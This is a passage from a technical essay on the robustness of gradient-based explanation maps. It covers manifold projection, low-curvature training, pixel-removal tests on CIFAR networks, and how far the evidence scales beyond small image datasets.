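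Limiting curvature doesn't prevent two models that agree on all real data from having different gradients. If all real data lie on the line $y=0$, the functions $x$ and $x+3y$ have the same outputs on the data and neither has any curvature, yet their gradients are 72 degrees apart. Using log-probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the predictions themselves differ away from the data.

Curved data do require some curvature. If the data lie on a circle of radius 10, a function that is zero on the circle and has a slope of 3 perpendicular to it must have a Hessian norm of at least 0.3 there. A limit on curvature would therefore restrict some alterations, especially where the data manifold bends sharply or the target map varies between images.

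Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the map that the data determine. They replace the map $h(x)$ with $P\,h(x)$, where $P$ projects onto the directions along the manifold at $x$. Two models with the same outputs on the data have the same derivatives in those directions, so their projected Gradient maps are identical.

They illustrate the idea with a loan classifier that has a weight of 0.9 on gender, 0.1 on income and 0 on tax paid. Tax is always 40% of income, so a different model can make the same decisions but have a map in which the financial features look far more important than gender. Projection turns both the original map $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$ and the altered model's map into $(0.9,\,0.086,\,0.034)$, which makes the reliance on gender visible again. But the projected map also gives tax some relevance, although the original model ignores it, because projection can't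 separate features that always change together.

For pictures, the directions along the manifold have to be estimated. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 pictures were too far apart for this, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, and used the directions in which its reconstructions can vary. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

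The projected maps of the original and altered networks looked very similar. They were less noisy than ordinary maps and considerably harder to manipulate when the alteration targeted them directly. Anders and colleagues warn that estimating the manifold is difficult and computationally demanding for high-dimensional data such as ImageNet. If the estimate were wrong, the map would again include some of the undetermined directions.

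### Stable maps can be wrong

A correct explanation map sometimes has to change quickly. For example, $\max(x,y)$ depends only on $x$ near $(1.01,\,1)$ and only on $y$ near $(1,\,1.01)$, so its gradients at these points are at right angles, although the points are only 0.014 apart. A map that stayed the same would be wrong about the function's local behaviour at one or both points. A map that is constant for all inputs is perfectly stable but explains nothing.

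Low-curvature training avoids this conflict by changing the function itself. It can also make a gradient more accurate in one precise sense. If the Hessian norm near a picture is at most $K$, then

$$\big|g(x+\delta)-g(x)-\nabla g(x)^\top\delta\big|\le\tfrac12K\|\delta\|^2 .$$

For a change of length 0.1, the gradient's prediction of the new score is off by at most 0.1 when $K=20$ and by at most 0.005 when $K=1$. Srinivas and colleagues use a version of this bound, divided by the slope, to motivate normalised curvature. (Their printed formula omits the square on the length of the perturbation.)

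People usually want to know about larger changes, such as what happens when part of the image is missing. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on CIFAR-100 with four ResNet-18 networks. The first had ordinary training, the second had a penalty on gradient length, and the third used score matching, which trains the logits to model the data by lowering the slope and the trace of the logit's Hessian. The fourth used anti-score-matching, which raises the trace instead. Lowering the trace does not necessarily lower the Hessian norm, because positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace.

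They first checked whether training had changed what the logits represent. They generated pictures by adjusting random inputs to raise a chosen class's logit, then used a separately trained classifier to predict each picture's class.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated pictures identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
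| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

Srinivas and Fleuret's pixel-removal test replaced the least relevant pixels in each map with the picture's average value. If a map identifies unimportant pixels correctly, the network should still recognise the picture. The networks trained with a gradient penalty or score matching kept the most accuracy, and the anti-score-matched network kept the least. The first two networks could instead just cope better with damaged pictures, whichever pixels are missing. The insertion scores that Joo and colleagues reported for their penalties have a similar problem, because each map was tested on the network that produced it.

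Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ran a second test in which all four networks supplied maps, but only the ordinary network classified the damaged pictures. Maps from the gradient-penalised and score-matched networks again did best, beating the ordinary network's own maps.

This rules out the first objection but raises another. If a different network's map predicts the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own gradient does, the test may mainly measure whether a map finds the object in the picture. Such a map would help predict the behaviour of almost any competent classifier, but it could still miss a peculiarity of the network being explained, such as reliance on a watermark.

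The test also removes pixels from the bottom of the ranking, so it is a weak check of whether the top pixels are in the right order. It provides some evidence that gradient penalties and score matching don't make maps less useful, though these methods reduce accuracy somewhat. It can't establish that lower curvature is the cause, because the penalties also change the slope and what the logits represent.

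### The scale of the evidence

Most tests of low-curvature training use small images or few classes. Srinivas and Fleuret used CIFAR, as did Srinivas and colleagues in their main experiments. In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues tested a larger network, a ViT-B/16, but trained it from scratch on the ten Imagenette classes. Researchers have attacked and certified explanation maps of full ImageNet classifiers, but usually without changing how the classifiers were trained. Wang and colleagues, however, tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

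These results may not carry over to large pretrained transformers. The low-curvature design by Srinivas and colleagues doesn't cover self-attention layers. Kernel attention can't reuse weights trained with softmax, so testing it on a large model would require retraining that model. The entropy theorem also assumes a fixed number of input tokens, which suits images of one size but not text of varying length. A more basic difficulty is that text has no equivalent of making every pixel slightly brighter, so researchers would have to decide whether a small change means swapping a word or moving the vectors that represent it.

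Recommendation systems are one example outside image classification. In *Stability of Explainable Recommendation*, Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra (2023) disturbed the weights of systems that explain a suggestion by listing product features. They scored the explanations by how well the listed features matched those that users had praised in reviews. For one system on Amazon electronics data, an adversarial disturbance lowered the explanation score from 0.059 to 0.025, while recommendation quality fell only from 0.489 to 0.467. Random noise of the same size left both almost unchanged. The gap between random and worst-case disturbances resembles the one for attribution maps, but this experiment changed the weights instead of the input and did not measure curvature.
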